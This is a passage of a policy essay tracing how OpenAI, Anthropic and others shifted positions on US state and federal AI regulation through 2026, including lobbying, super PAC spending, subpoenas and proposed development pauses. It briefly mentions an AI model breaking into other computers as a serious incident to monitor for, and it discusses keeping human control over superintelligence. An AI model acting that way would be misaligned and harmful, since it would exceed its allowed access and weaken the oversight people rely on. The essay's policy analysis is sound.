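This was a real shift for OpenAI from Kwon's August 2024 letter. A charitable explanation is that two nearly identical laws are not much of a patchwork. A less charitable one is that by December both laws were mild and Hochul was going to sign New York's anyway.

In September 2026 California added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised framework for AI auditors and independent verification organisations. California was the third state with such a scheme, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Neither law requires developers to hire these auditors or organisations, so a company could support both without accepting a new duty. The laws matter mainly because, if California later requires audits, developers will find it harder to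 use the old excuse that nobody is qualified to carry them out.

### Did anyone ask for equally strict federal rules?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to freeze state AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the freeze in June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he understood the wish to avoid inconsistent laws but called the freeze "far too blunt an instrument" because states would lose the ability to act while there was no national policy as a backstop. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

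The proposal was historically unusual. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at how Congress had overridden state laws on earlier technologies and found that it typically did so only when it had a federal rule to replace them. Congress usually wanted to stop conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to prevent one state from imposing its preferences on the others, or to draw on federal expertise. OpenAI had made versions of all three arguments, but none of them justifies freeing a company from state duties before it has any federal ones.

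In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating.

OpenAI and Google wanted the federal government to take over AI regulation from the states, but neither proposed federal duties to match SB 1047, or even SB 53. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that firms working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state bills. Google asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that would have required developers to evaluate advanced systems. The companies could have backed it, though they might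 reasonably have disliked it because it went further than SB 53.

Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that frontier safety is best handled nationally and that a patchwork is undesirable. Unlike OpenAI, it supported state rules in the meantime, because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In July 2025 it published a proposal for a federal transparency law with duties much like those in SB 53. It was the only developer that asked Congress for rules about as strict as California's, and the only one that opposed overriding California's rules without such a federal law.

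By 2026 the debate had moved to narrower proposals, such as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would block some state laws for three years instead of ten. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, thought even three years was too long. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argued that many legislatures working in parallel will notice dangers that a single regulator would miss, and that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further.

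### Political spending and the subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was still working on SB 53, opponents of AI regulation launched two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed one, Leading the Future, and Meta set up the other for California. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million between them, according to a New York Times figure repeated in *California's newly signed AI law*. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025.

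Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. So when OpenAI welcomed the act in December, its president, Brockman, was paying to defeat the act's sponsor. Brockman was spending his own money, and a company does not control its executives' donations. But he is one of the two or three people who decide what OpenAI does, and he spent far more than the company could have been fined under RAISE in a normal year.

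In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was a tenth of what Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged. It is stronger evidence of Anthropic's views than an endorsement, which costs nothing. But election spending also buys a company influence over how legislators write the rules.

OpenAI also faced criticism for how it treated supporters of SB 53. In October 2025 Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company had formally issued it as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, but used it to request documents about SB 53 and Calvin's private messages with legislators. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it.

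Kwon answered that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief in support of Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the organisation. That was a fair question to ask a group that had entered a lawsuit, and Musk had a motive to fund OpenAI's critics. Encode said he had not funded it. But Kwon's answer explains only part of the request. OpenAI also asked for documents about a state bill, which would mostly have shown how the campaign for that bill worked rather than whether Musk was funding Encode. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that receives such a demand during a legislative fight has to spend time and money on lawyers.

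In April 2026, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a new OpenAI policy paper was "a real improvement" on its predecessors, with good ideas on auditing, incident reporting and government limits on some uses of AI. He also pointed to the money OpenAI executives were putting into Leading the Future.

### OpenAI asks California for more

On August 21, 2026, two years after Kwon's letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into other computers, and to set stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the company had lobbied against the original law.

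The obvious cause of OpenAI's change of mind was the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier. The attack was a good reason to change, because it was new evidence that bore directly on the duties OpenAI requested. OpenAI had also already taken on some of those duties. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had paused some work on an upcoming model, Astra.

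A company that has borne a cost has a motive to make its competitors bear it too. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could act as a "moat" around established developers, but that they might still be needed. SB 53 as it stands would give established developers little such protection, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The start-ups Kimura had in mind would be exempt unless legislators widened the law. Lehane had asked in 2025 for smaller developers to be spared such burdens.

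A week later, OpenAI strongly supported a bill on children's use of chatbots in a letter headed *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). As enacted, SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue the company. OpenAI can therefore support a California law that includes both audits and lawsuits. This is consistent with Kwon's 2024 statement that states should deal with more local harms, but it makes it harder to explain OpenAI's resistance to frontier rules as a general dislike of liability.

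People had also changed jobs since 2024, which made it harder to group SB 1047's critics and defenders by company. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, had served as a White House adviser by the time SB 53 reached its final stages. He told Transformer then that SB 53 might be worth passing. By November 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to the introduction to Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*.

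OpenAI's new interest in regulation had limits. At the end of September, while Newsom was deciding on the year's last bills, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed what WilmerHale described as a federal approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, OpenAI called for shared national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting.

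### The proposals of November 30, 2026

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other on November 30. Both wanted developers to stop making models more capable until they could show that their safeguards were good enough, but the two proposals differed on who should enforce the pause.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out the principles that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026) and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

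As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier in a call for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, its perplexity is

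exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would score 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. Like the compute threshold in SB 1047, the score measures general ability and does not show whether a model is dangerous. That was one of the industry's complaints about the bill's threshold in 2024. Altman and Brockman partly addressed this by saying the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

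They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", so Downes, who writes about learning and technology, was too dismissive in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But Altman and Brockman argued that the industry needs shared rules because a cautious lab otherwise falls behind. The same reasoning applies to a voluntary agreement, which the least cautious lab can decline to sign or quietly break.

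In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block training runs as well as releases. The risk assessments would include models that a company uses only internally. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

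This goes far beyond SB 1047, under which no official could have stopped a model before training, and far beyond what Anthropic wanted in 2024, when Amodei objected even to injunctions before any harm. But he had also predicted that stricter rules might make sense in two to three years, and he asked for them two years and three months later. Few of those who argued in 2024 that the science was immature gave a date, and only Amodei has visibly acted on his. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said he changed his position because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer (Amodei, 2026).

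Anthropic's support for a slowdown can also be read less generously. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could preserve its lead, though a limit on models' abilities restricts the most capable company first. Karpf's main complaint was that the industry should not police itself. Amodei's November plan answers this better than his September plan did, because it would give a government agency the power to block a model.

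Amodei also acted without waiting for a law. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Like OpenAI's pause, these measures are voluntary, and the company can reverse them.

Political calculation may have influenced both companies. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Parekh reported that Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill for 2027. A developer that expects regulation has good reason to publish its preferred version first. Amodei proposed powers that Congress could write into that bill, such as the authority to block a training run. Altman and Brockman would let the laboratories agree on limits, and Parekh found no role for government in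 their essay.
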